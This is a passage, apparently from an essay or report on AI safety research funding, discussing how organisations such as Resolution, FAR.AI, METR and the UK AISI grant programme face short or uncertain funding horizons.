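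Institutions can also have short funding horizons. Resolution started with a single funder and hoped to raise money from others once it could show results. FAR.AI, another research non-profit, is less exposed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments from several sources, though these include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also had some protection because its 2024 income exceeded its expenses by $5.4 million, enough to cover about eight more months at that year's rate of spending.

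Government programmes can stop just as suddenly. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. It now says on the project's page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had turned down a job to prepare for the summer round would have had to look for money elsewhere.
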